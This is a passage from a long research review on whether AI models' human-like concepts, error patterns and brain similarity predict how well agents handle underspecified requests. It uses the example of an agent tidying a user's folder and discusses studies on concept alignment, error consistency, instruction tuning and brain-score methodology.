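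In the third experiment, the prompts named the dimensions. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 of them, including emotion, morality and social content, by scoring statements such as "I relate this word to morality". The best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can apply these dimensions when a prompt names them but, unlike people, do not bring them up on their own.

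This difference matters for underspecified instructions. An agent would probably say yes if asked whether a frank pricing note would embarrass the user in front of a client. But the request to tidy the folder doesn't mention embarrassment, so the agent has to think of it unprompted, which is closer to the listing task. The parallel is loose, because an agent that opens the note has far more information than a single noun provides, and listing associations differs from deciding what to do. Still, a developer who tests an agent's concepts only by asking it for ratings could overestimate how often it will use them.

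An older result supports the same conclusion. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the concepts of people and language models by having them list features, choose between items and rate pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure across the tasks, while the structure of the models' concepts changed with the task.

### The average person and this user

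All of these studies compare models with many people, but the folder belongs to one person. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much concepts differ between people. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about politicians, and everyone answered each question twice.

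People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues then grouped the people who answered alike, allowing for that much inconsistency. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept in their samples, and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They estimate that at least ten to thirty versions of a common concept exist in the population. (They also report 50% agreement between two random people, with a range of 33% to 62%. That figure is hard to interpret, since on a question with two answers, pairs drawn from a large group should agree at least half the time on average.)

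In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. "Tidy" is more like "graceful" than "feathered", because people can disagree about what counts as tidy.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. At all levels of actual agreement up to about 80%, participants tended to expect about two-thirds of other people to answer as they did. Someone who writes "tidy" may therefore assume the word needs no explanation, and would make the same mistake with a human assistant.

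Averaging can hide this variation. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, 100 captions describing them. The average arrangement of the photographs correlated with the average arrangement of the captions at 0.78, but individuals' arrangements correlated at only 0.16.

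A simple model shows why the two numbers can differ so much. Suppose each person's judgements are the sum of a part that everyone shares and an independent personal part, and that two people's judgements correlate at r. Then the averages of two groups of n people correlate at

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

and a system that reproduced the shared part perfectly would correlate with any one person at √r. If r is 0.16 and n is 63, the group averages correlate at 0.92. The perfect system would correlate with a particular user at only 0.40, and so account for 16% of the variation in that user's judgements. It would still be a better guide to the user than a randomly chosen person, who would correlate at 0.16. This may be part of the reason why some models in Xu and colleagues' study were closer to individual people than those people were to one another.

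The personal part in this calculation includes slips and passing moods, which no agent could or should match. Marti and colleagues' repeated questions suggest that much of the personal part is stable, at least within a session. The ceiling is low even when thousands of people judge ordinary objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates it at about 68% for odd-one-out choices in THINGS, and the model representations it tested scored lower.

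### "Tidy" in one folder

No study described here tested the word "tidy", but the same method would work. The user and the agent would each see triples of files from the folder and pick the odd one out. They would probably agree about most of the obvious groups, such as contracts, invoices and holiday photos. The informative triples would include an unusual file. For example, an email thread in which the two sides settled the price looks like correspondence, but the user may treat it as part of the contract.

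The questions would also have to include the instruction, because which items seem alike can depend on the purpose. Asked to set apart one of the pricing note, the signed contract and the lunch menu with no purpose in mind, most people would probably choose the menu. If the client were about to see the screen, the user might choose the contract, because it is the only one that should be visible. An agent could match the user on general similarity and still miss this distinction.

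A test would then need to compare the agent's answers with both the average of many users' answers and this user's own. How consistently this user answered repeated questions would limit how closely the agent could be expected to match them. If the agent matched the average well but this user poorly, it would have learned what "tidy" usually means but not what this user means by it.

Such a test is practical for research but not for everyday use. Twelve files make 220 triples, and at five seconds each the user would spend 18 minutes answering, probably longer than it would take to tidy the folder. An agent could take less of the user's time by learning from how they arranged their last project.

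## Comparing the mistakes of models and people

Even an agent that groups files much as the user does will misfile some of them. Suppose it puts the email thread that settled the price under "correspondence", as a new human assistant might. The user could have predicted that mistake, but might also overlook it when checking the folder. Human-like mistakes can therefore help or harm, and weighing the two effects requires measuring how human-like a model's mistakes are.

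### Agreement beyond chance

Two sorters who are each right most of the time will agree about most files, even if they work in completely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to subtract this chance agreement. If the sorters' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that they are both right or both wrong is

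expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

Suppose a person files 90 of 100 documents correctly and an agent files 80 correctly. By chance, both would be right on 72 documents and both wrong on two, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80 documents, they share five mistakes, and κ is (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A κ of zero means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different documents. κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. Here the agent makes at least ten mistakes that the person doesn't, so κ cannot exceed 0.62.

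The measure doesn't account for which wrong answer was given. A person who files a contract under invoices and an agent that files it under holiday photos count as agreeing, because both are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. The measure also needs a correct answer for every item, which is harder to supply for a request to tidy a folder than for a picture of a cat.

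### How human-like the mistakes are

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on several sets of altered pictures. One set combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The results for that set were:

| Comparison | Average κ |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.331 |
| People and AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 | 0.080 |
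| People and ResNet-50, a standard classifier | 0.068 |
| People and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired classifier | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The most relevant model is CORnet-S, which its developers built to do well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that measures, among other things, how well a model predicts the firing of neurons in monkeys. They called it the best current model of the main object-recognition pathway in primates, but its mistakes were no more human-like than those of ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also compared error consistency with all six Brain-Score measures and found at most a weak relationship. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the pictures with conflicting textures.

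Newer vision models score higher. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on images unlike their training data, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 and calls the remaining differences from people quite large. The top of that range exceeds the 0.331 between two people in the earlier study, but the two studies used different pictures. Each picture in the newer test had only one human response, so the data cannot be used to measure how consistent people would have been with one another.

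Reading a chart is closer to office work than naming an object is. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of chart reading. The similarity between each model's pattern of errors and people's was far below the noise ceiling, which here reflects how well people's own error patterns agree. GPT-4V, now an old model, came closest.

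*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares people's descriptions of scenes with those of models, including more recent ones. Only one type of error remains significant in the recent models, and it suggests that they sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do. This type also changed the descriptions least. Over all the models in the study, descriptions without errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to people's descriptions, compared with 0.56 for descriptions with this error and 0.47 for those that misunderstood the scene. A model can therefore make a mistake for a reason that a person wouldn't and still produce a fairly normal description.

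### When models failed at easy questions

Users could benefit from a much looser resemblance, in which models struggled only with questions that people find hard. A user could then delegate the easy work and check the rest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open BLOOM family. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to predict text. Developers had trained the others further with instruction tuning, human feedback or both.

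The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical changes to a text, such as shortening the talks in a conference agenda. For science, the researchers used existing human judgements of difficulty. For the other topics, they used a feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted each feature to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and the agenda task scored 55.

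Zhou and colleagues averaged each model's results over 15 natural phrasings. They sorted the responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and avoidance, which included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, except when the BLOOM models did addition. People's sense of difficulty was therefore a useful guide, but it did not identify a range of difficulty in which the models could be relied on to be correct. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level, with science scores corrected for guessing. The one clear success was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

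The further training made models more accurate and less sensitive to phrasing, although phrasing still affected their answers to some questions. It also made wrong answers more common, because models now answered questions they had previously avoided. Avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and it rarely increased as quickly as errors did when questions became harder. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by penalising answers that hedged or looked uncertain. Agents have a similar fault when they guess at a missing detail they could have asked about.

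A second study with human participants tested whether people could catch the mistakes. They judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. With people checking its answers, the model was safe to use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify and participants accepted few wrong ones. On other questions, they often judged wrong answers to be correct, even when they could recognise the question as hard, so they were not using their sense of difficulty to decide when to be suspicious.

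Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples are anecdotal, and the models are now two years old.

### The easiest questions in 2026

Leading models now do much better on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they could solve every family at least once.

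The models scored lower on consistency. To pass a family on the stricter measure, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The five best models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families. If its mistakes had been independent, all sixteen of its answers would have been correct in only 70% of families. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families, which makes them easier to avoid.

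Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of all errors concerned a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% were miscounts. An agent that sorts a folder by reading file names and text is likely to be more reliable than one that works from screenshots or scanned contracts.

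These mistakes look unhuman partly because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would produce such mistakes. Every original question had to be easy for people, be answered wrongly by at least one model in a trial panel, and make a wrong answer look absurd. The results therefore show that leading models still make some strange mistakes, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on one attempt at the original questions, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores on the full set.

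### Mistakes that follow from expectations

Some of the mistakes that models make have a familiar human cause. People judge an argument more leniently when they already believe its conclusion. For example:

- All contracts are signed documents.
- Some signed documents are confidential.
- Therefore, some contracts are confidential.

The conclusion is probably true of most offices, but it doesn't follow, because the confidential documents could all be something other than contracts. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that language models also reasoned more accurately when logic and common belief agreed. The models they tested predate today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This could weaken the bias, so the result does not establish that current models have it.

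A more recent test, *Seeing is Believing* (2026), shows models images that contain something unexpected. Each question offers one answer that matches the image and three that match common sense, and the wording gives no hint that anything is unusual. Models' expectations interfered most on scientific and mathematical images and least on questions about physical properties.

So expectations can still lead a model to misread what it is given, at least with images. But the test used only clear images that supported a single answer, so a person who looked carefully should get them right. A model can share a human bias and still make mistakes that most people would not. In the folder, it might assume that anything called "draft" is disposable, as a hurried person would, and still assume this after reading a draft that records the agreed price.

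### A second model as the checker

A user who worries about sharing the agent's blind spots might have another model check its work, but that only helps if the two models make different mistakes. In Geirhos and colleagues' study, classifiers agreed with one another far more than people did, and κ reached 0.793 for two classifiers with different designs.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. If q₁ and q₂ are the two error rates, the share of items that both get wrong is

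shared = q₁q₂ + κ(1 − expected) ÷ 2.

Two models that each misfile 20 of 100 documents would share four mistakes if they erred independently. With a κ of 0.7, they would share about fifteen, so the second model would repeat three-quarters of the first one's mistakes. The person in the earlier example, with an error rate of 10% and a κ of 0.23, would repeat only a quarter of the first model's mistakes.

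These values of κ come from image classifiers and should not be applied to current agents, but several newer studies also find that models fail together. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that, before it added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed the same 16% of its 2,876 visual items in all three runs.

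Models sometimes even give the same wrong answer. On one item from *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning, nine models were wrong, and six of them answered "stay the same". That answer would have been right if the question had not introduced a change. A user who saw six models agree might take it as strong confirmation of the answer, although all six had overlooked the same detail.

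### Foreseeing mistakes and catching them

Mineault and colleagues argue in their survey that human-like mistakes are preferable because people can foresee them. This assumes that people can forecast a model's abilities reasonably well. A drawback is that a person who would have made the same mistake may not recognise it.

Suppose a person and an agent each file the same 100 documents. The person misfiles 10, all among the 20 they find hardest, and the agent misfiles 20. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, about four will fall among the 20 documents the person finds hardest. If its mistakes are more human-like, ten might. Suppose also that the person catches the agent's mistakes only on documents they would have filed correctly themselves.

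| | Unrelated mistakes (κ = 0) | More human-like mistakes (κ = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistakes among the 20 hardest documents | 4 | 10 |
| Mistakes caught by checking all 100 | 18 | 15 |
| Mistakes caught by checking only the 20 hardest | 2 | 5 |

Someone who checks all of an agent's work does better with an agent whose mistakes are unlike their own, while someone who checks only the difficult cases does better with a human-like agent, because its mistakes are in those cases. Most people delegate to save time, so the human-like agent suits them better, provided they know which documents are hard and check those carefully. In Zhou and colleagues' second study, participants often recognised hard questions but accepted the wrong answers anyway.

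The table also depends on the agent making much the same mistakes each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much of a model's error is "incoherent", meaning it comes from random variation between runs rather than a consistent tendency. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent they became, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If an agent misfiles different documents every Monday, nobody can predict which ones, even if its concepts are human-like. The paper's finding suggests that an agent's mistakes on a long tidying job may be harder to predict than its mistakes on any of the short questions in these tests.

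### Mistakes about what the user left out

Users usually leave a detail out of a request because they thought it too obvious to mention or because they did not think of it at all.

Being able to foresee an agent's mistakes is the greater benefit when a user leaves out a detail because it seems obvious. A user who knows that the agent understands "archive" but often misjudges unusual drafts can leave out the definition and add a sentence about the drafts. Such a warning also protects files better than a later check when deletion can't be undone.

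Being able to predict an agent's mistakes doesn't help with the user's own oversights. A user who has forgotten that the frank pricing note is in the folder won't warn the agent about it. If the agent also overlooks the note, the tidied folder will look right to both of them. This resembles the AM-Bench runs that finished normally but broke an omitted rule. Checking the folder against the original request wouldn't reveal the problem, because the request doesn't mention the note either.

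Shared blind spots therefore seem the more serious concern when an agent acts on an incomplete request. A user can prevent a foreseeable mistake by adding a sentence, but only if they have noticed the gap. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Zhou and colleagues' participants checked answers to complete questions, and people checking their own folders know more about what they want. They would probably notice a missing contract, whoever misfiled it. They are less likely to notice a note they had forgotten about, unless the agent lists the files the client will be able to see.

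## Whether models with higher brain scores follow instructions better

If brain similarity helps models follow instructions, models with higher brain scores should follow instructions better than others of similar size. The closest evidence comes from studies of instruction tuning, which trains a language model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Two detailed studies compared brain scores with and without this training, and one found a modest rise while the other found no effect.

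### A rise after instruction tuning

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 25 models with between 77 million and 33 billion parameters. Eight were base models, five from Google's T5 family and three from Meta's LLaMA family, and the other 17 were instruction-tuned versions of those eight. The fMRI recordings came from three experiments. In two of them, which Schrimpf and colleagues had already used, people read short passages or listened to stories. In the third, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. Each model's score came from its best layer and covered only the brain's language regions.

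Instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6.2% (6.9% for the short passages, 8.0% for the stories and 3.8% for Harry Potter). To test whether the instructions mattered, the researchers tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples, then repeated the training with the instruction deleted from every example. The brain score rose both times, but more with the instructions, so part of the gain came from learning to respond to instructions and part from the extra text.

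Tuning raised the brain score in 13 of the 17 comparisons, but two tuned versions of one model, T5-large, account for about 40% of the average gain. Before tuning, T5-large scored only 0.082 on the stories, less than half the score of the smaller T5-base, so it had plenty of room to improve. Aw and colleagues also tested four pairs of GPT-2 models, which they left out of the 25 because these models did little better than chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All four had lower brain scores after tuning. In a preliminary check of four newer pairs from the Gemma and LLaMA-2 families, two scores rose, one fell and one stayed the same.

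For the short passages and the stories, Aw and colleagues used software based on Schrimpf and colleagues' methods, so shuffled splits may have affected those results too. They found the smallest gain on the Harry Potter data, for which they held out whole scanning runs.

Tuning did not make the models' behaviour more like that of human readers. The researchers correlated how hard each word was for a model to predict with how long 179 people took to read it. In half of the tuned models, this correlation stayed the same or fell. In one tuned version of T5-base, it fell from 0.333 to 0.152.

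### What the high-scoring models were good at

Aw and colleagues then examined which abilities correlated with brain scores across the 17 tuned models. They measured these abilities with MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 difficult problem-solving tasks.

| Property of the model | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of the number of parameters) | 0.95 |
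| World knowledge (MMLU) | 0.81 |
| World knowledge (5 BIG-Bench Hard tasks) | 0.68 |
| All 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Algorithmic reasoning (8 tasks) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Language understanding (3 tasks) | 0.16 (not significant) |

Language understanding is the closest of these to interpreting an instruction, and it had the weakest relationship in the table. But with only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. These benchmarks also consist of complete questions with correct answers, so they do not test what a model does when the user leaves something out.

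Of the 25 models, T5-XXL without instruction tuning had the highest brain score, 0.246. Someone choosing an agent by brain score alone would therefore have picked it over every model trained to follow instructions.

### How much of the correlation is size

Size could account for the link between knowledge and brain scores. A partial correlation estimates how strongly the two would correlate among models of the same size. With B for brain score, K for knowledge and S for size,

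partial r = (r_BK − r_BS × r_KS) ÷ √[(1 − r_BS²)(1 − r_KS²)].

Aw and colleagues report the first two correlations, 0.81 and 0.95, but not the one between size and knowledge. If it were 0.80, the numerator would be 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05 and the denominator about 0.19, so the correlation of 0.81 would shrink to about 0.27.

In the published results for individual models, size and knowledge correlate at about 0.88. Using that figure, the partial correlation is about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

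This doesn't prove that knowledge is irrelevant, because the result depends heavily on the assumed correlation between size and knowledge. If that correlation were 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.65, and at 0.90 it would be −0.33. Brain score and size are so closely correlated in this sample that their effects can't be separated. The five tuned models with three billion parameters give a more direct comparison. Their MMLU scores ranged from 34% to 49%, but their brain scores all fell between 0.193 and 0.201.

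Aw and colleagues argue that size alone cannot explain brain scores, because Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of LLaMA-13B, scored 0.229 while the larger, untuned LLaMA-33B scored 0.227. LLaMA-7B also scored higher than LLaMA-13B, though neither was tuned. For most of these models, a user who knew the number of parameters would have learned little more from the brain score.

### No effect in a study of readers

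Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, used recordings of 50 people reading five English science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They compared four sizes of GPT-2, four sizes of LLaMA (up to 65 billion parameters) and several instruction-tuned models, including versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

The researchers based their predictions on attention weights instead of activations. When a model processes a word, each of its attention heads gives every earlier word a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Readers do something loosely similar when their eyes jump back to an earlier word. For each of the 7,388 pairs of words within the sentences, the researchers counted the backward jumps and added up the brain activity recorded at those moments. They then tried to predict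 both totals from the attention weights.

Larger models predicted both the eye movements and the brain activity better. Tuned and base models of the same size did equally well. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared LLaMA 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with brain recordings from people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

Another test came closer to following an instruction. The listeners answered multiple-choice questions about the audiobook while still in the scanner, and the researchers predicted their brain activity from the models' responses to the same questions. Tuning had no consistent effect on the scores, lowering the smaller model's from 0.219 to 0.211 and raising the larger model's from 0.243 to 0.259.

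In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked what justified using attention weights, and another, Samuel Nastase, asked for the usual analysis of activations. The published paper explains that people did not read the words in order, so a model given the words in the order they were read would produce meaningless activations. For example, the first participant looked at the words of "Could humans live on Mars some day" in the order "humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day".

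Nastase also warned that larger models have more attention heads, which makes it easier for a regression to fit noise. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and LLaMA-65B has 64. The published brain analysis tests its predictions on held-out sentences, which removes most of that advantage. But 64 predictors are still more likely than 12 to include a useful one.

### Why the two studies differ

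| | Aw and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the predictions | Activations | Attention weights |
| Texts | Short passages, stories, a chapter of a novel | Science articles, an audiobook |
| Part of the brain | Language regions | Whole brain |
| Tuned models | 12 based on T5, 5 on LLaMA | Based on LLaMA, LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral |
| Effect of instruction tuning | +6.2% | None |

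The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Three tuned models appear in both: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. In Aw and colleagues' results, their scores differed from their base models' by +4.0%, −1.3% and +4.1%. Most of the 6.2% average gain came from T5 models, which Gao and colleagues did not test. That gain was also small in absolute terms, only about 0.01 in the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

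Attention weights may also be the wrong measure for detecting an effect. Gao and colleagues found that tuning barely changed most models' attention weights on ordinary sentences, so it could hardly have made those weights much better or worse at predicting brain activity. Adding "Please translate this sentence into German" before a sentence changed the tuned models' attention significantly more than adding a string of random words did. The base models showed no such difference. Tuning had evidently taught the models something about instructions, but the people in the scanner were reading about science and had no instruction to follow.

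The two studies also used different baselines. Before making their predictions, Gao and colleagues removed attention patterns that all the models share, such as a focus on the first word or the previous one. Aw and colleagues did not similarly correct for simple features of the text, such as a sentence's position.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues, including Nastase, propose another explanation in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026). They used either prompts or further training to turn LLaMA-3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 into "experts" on six kinds of content, such as social or numerical. They tested whether each expert was the best at predicting activity in the brain regions that earlier studies associate with its subject. Matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. Training on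 irrelevant styles, such as pirate English, did not produce this pattern.

Yet turning LLaMA-3 into experts changed its accuracy at predicting activity across the whole brain by only 0.1% with prompts and 1.0% with training. Sourati and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' whole-brain average may have hidden a similar shift between regions. This can't be the full explanation, because Gao and colleagues also searched for clusters where tuned and base models differed and found none.

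Studies with other materials have found larger effects. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) used brain recordings of people watching films, and reports that instruction-tuned video models matched the brain about 15% better than multimodal models without such tuning. The models' representations changed with the instruction, which suggests that the choice of task affects the score. The tuned and untuned models may also differ in ways other than tuning.

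### Longer lists of numbers

In both main studies, larger models have higher brain scores, but Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, argue that this may mostly be a side effect of how researchers calculate the scores. The smallest GPT-2 represents each word with 768 numbers, and the largest OPT model uses 9,216. A regression that uses more numbers can fit the brain recordings better even if the larger model is no more brain-like.

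The researchers first reproduced the usual trend of larger models doing better. They tested 25 models, including some from the newer Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, on five datasets of reading times, eye movements and fMRI, and the larger models did significantly better on three.

They then studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers also released untrained copies. An untrained copy has random weights but produces lists of the same length, so subtracting its score from the trained model's score shows what training adds. For example, a small model might score 0.20 and its untrained copy 0.12, while a large model scores 0.24 and its copy 0.21. The large model has the higher score, but training adds only 0.03 to it, compared with 0.08 for the small model.

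The real results followed this pattern. On four of the five datasets, the untrained copies also improved with size at every depth tested. In 14 of 20 tests (five datasets at four depths), the contribution of training shrank significantly as models grew, and it did not increase significantly in any test. On three datasets, including both fMRI datasets, training's contribution fell to zero once models reached a few billion parameters.

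An untrained network can predict brain activity because it still mixes each word with the words before it. Its activations therefore carry traces of the recent text, and a regression can pick out the traces that happen to correlate with the recordings. Some of them may reflect things the brain also tracks, in which case subtracting the whole untrained score removes too much. The main comparison also covers only one family of models. *From Language to Cognition* offers a partial check, as it took the same number of activations from every model. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that brain scores neither rose nor fell with model size.

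This problem weakens the 0.95 correlation Aw and colleagues found between brain score and model size, but not their comparison of tuned and base models, because a tuned model and its base have equally long lists of activations. Their Harry Potter results allow a rough check on the effect of size, because they compressed every model's activations to ten numbers before making predictions. On that dataset, neither the LLaMA nor the T5 models' scores rose steadily with size. The LLaMA scores fell from 0.118 at 7 billion parameters to 0.109 at 33 billion. The T5 scores stayed between 0.071 and 0.074 up to 3 billion parameters and reached 0.096 at 11 billion.

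### The missing comparison

Neither Aw and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured intent recovery, and no published study seems to compare it with brain scores across models. Benchmarks of incomplete instructions, such as LHAW and AM-Bench, contain no brain data.

Sourati and colleagues compare brain similarity with one kind of behaviour, how strongly each expert favoured its own subject. Base models that produced more specialised experts also produced experts that better matched the corresponding brain regions, but with only three base models, this is weak evidence that brain scores predict behaviour. Among the six experts made from the same base model, the most specialised were not the ones that matched best, which is some evidence against it.

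There is also little data on current models. The newest ones in these studies are open models such as Qwen3 and Phi-4, in versions with at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't compute brain scores for the leading commercial models because their activations aren't public.

Researchers could test this directly on open models. For each model, they would need a brain score that passes the checks for artefacts and a score for how well it handles incomplete instructions, measured in the same harness for every model. They would have to control for size, list length and instruction tuning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85 independent models, far more than 17, and several tuned versions of one base model are not independent. Alternatively, they could change the brain similarity of a single model while keeping its size the same,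 as *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* does.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's own representations

Representations can predict some kinds of behaviour without any brain data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied how training a model to follow one value affects its others. Training a model to be more empathetic, for example, can also make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

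The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four open base models on one value at a time, using 49 of the values and two training methods, and tested them in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If a is the share of scenarios in which a model originally acted on some other value, and a′ is the share after training, the effect of the training is

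(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) ÷ a if it falls.

If training on honesty raises the share of fair actions from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, so the effect is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. One method represents a value by the difference between a model's activations when it gives answers that support the value and when it gives answers that oppose it. Two values are similar if their differences point in similar directions. The best methods based on activations predicted the effects with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. The highest possible score for any measure of this kind was about 0.89.

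They also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar activations, the model tended to keep to them better after the researchers inserted a message that violated them (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to how well the models kept to them.

These experiments concern values rather than missing details in a request. Liu and colleagues used representations to predict behaviour, then measured that behaviour in situations outside the training, a step that research on brain scores lacks. A comparable study of the folder agent would record its activations as it handles drafts and contracts, predict which files it would wrongly delete, and count the deletions. Even with representations taken from the same base model and from examples of the relevant behaviour, a correlation of 0.45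 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Brain scores based on reading or listening would probably predict an agent's behaviour less well.

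## Changing a model's similarity to people and measuring what follows

Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of brain similarity from the effects of size and training when they compare different models. They can avoid much of this problem by making one copy of a model more or less brain-like and comparing it with another copy that went through similar training. Both copies have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same text, so neither size nor training text can explain a difference between them.

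An experiment can also show the direction of an effect. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) found that training four language models on book summaries raised their brain scores, although three of the four became no better at predicting words. In that study, a new ability increased brain similarity. If this happens often, capable models will tend to have high brain scores even if the similarity doesn't help them.

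Researchers change a model's similarity to the brain by adjusting its weights, which may change other things too. They therefore have to show that the brain score changed on recordings not used in training. They also need a control model that matches the treated one in everything except the link to the brain, which is much harder to achieve.

### Removing what predicts the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva tested whether a model gets worse at language when it loses its similarity to human brains. They used BERT and GPT-2, which each have a little over 100 million parameters, and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of Harry Potter and six who read eleven stories from a radio show.

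Their method relies on how models learn. During training, a program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it to make the error smaller. These corrections, called gradients, pass backwards from the output through the model's layers. Merlin and Toneva reversed some of them:

1. They attached two "heads" to the model. One predicts words, and the other predicts a reader's brain activity from the same activations.
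2. They trained the brain head to predict the recordings as well as it could.
3. They flipped the sign of the brain head's corrections before these reached the rest of the model. The feedback that improves the head then pushes the model's own weights towards activations that are useless for predicting brain activity.
4. They passed the word head's corrections back unchanged, so that the model stayed good at predicting words.

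The combined loss, the quantity that training reduces, was

loss = 0.1 × word loss − 10 × average r²,

where r is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in a voxel. The brain head reduces the loss by raising r², and the flipped corrections make the rest of the model lower it. The square matters because a correlation of −0.3 is as informative as one of 0.3, since anyone could turn the predictions upside down. Only a correlation near zero means that the information has gone.

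For the control, Merlin and Toneva repeated the procedure with the brain images shuffled, so that they no longer matched the text. They also made a third, brain-tuned version by using the images in their original order without flipping the corrections, which raises brain similarity.

They then tested all the versions on more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the answer from the model's representations. One probe was trained to detect the wrong verb in "the cucumber were hurled into the air", and others to identify negation or the role of a phrase. They ran every probe six times with different random settings and counted a "win" when one version did significantly better than another.

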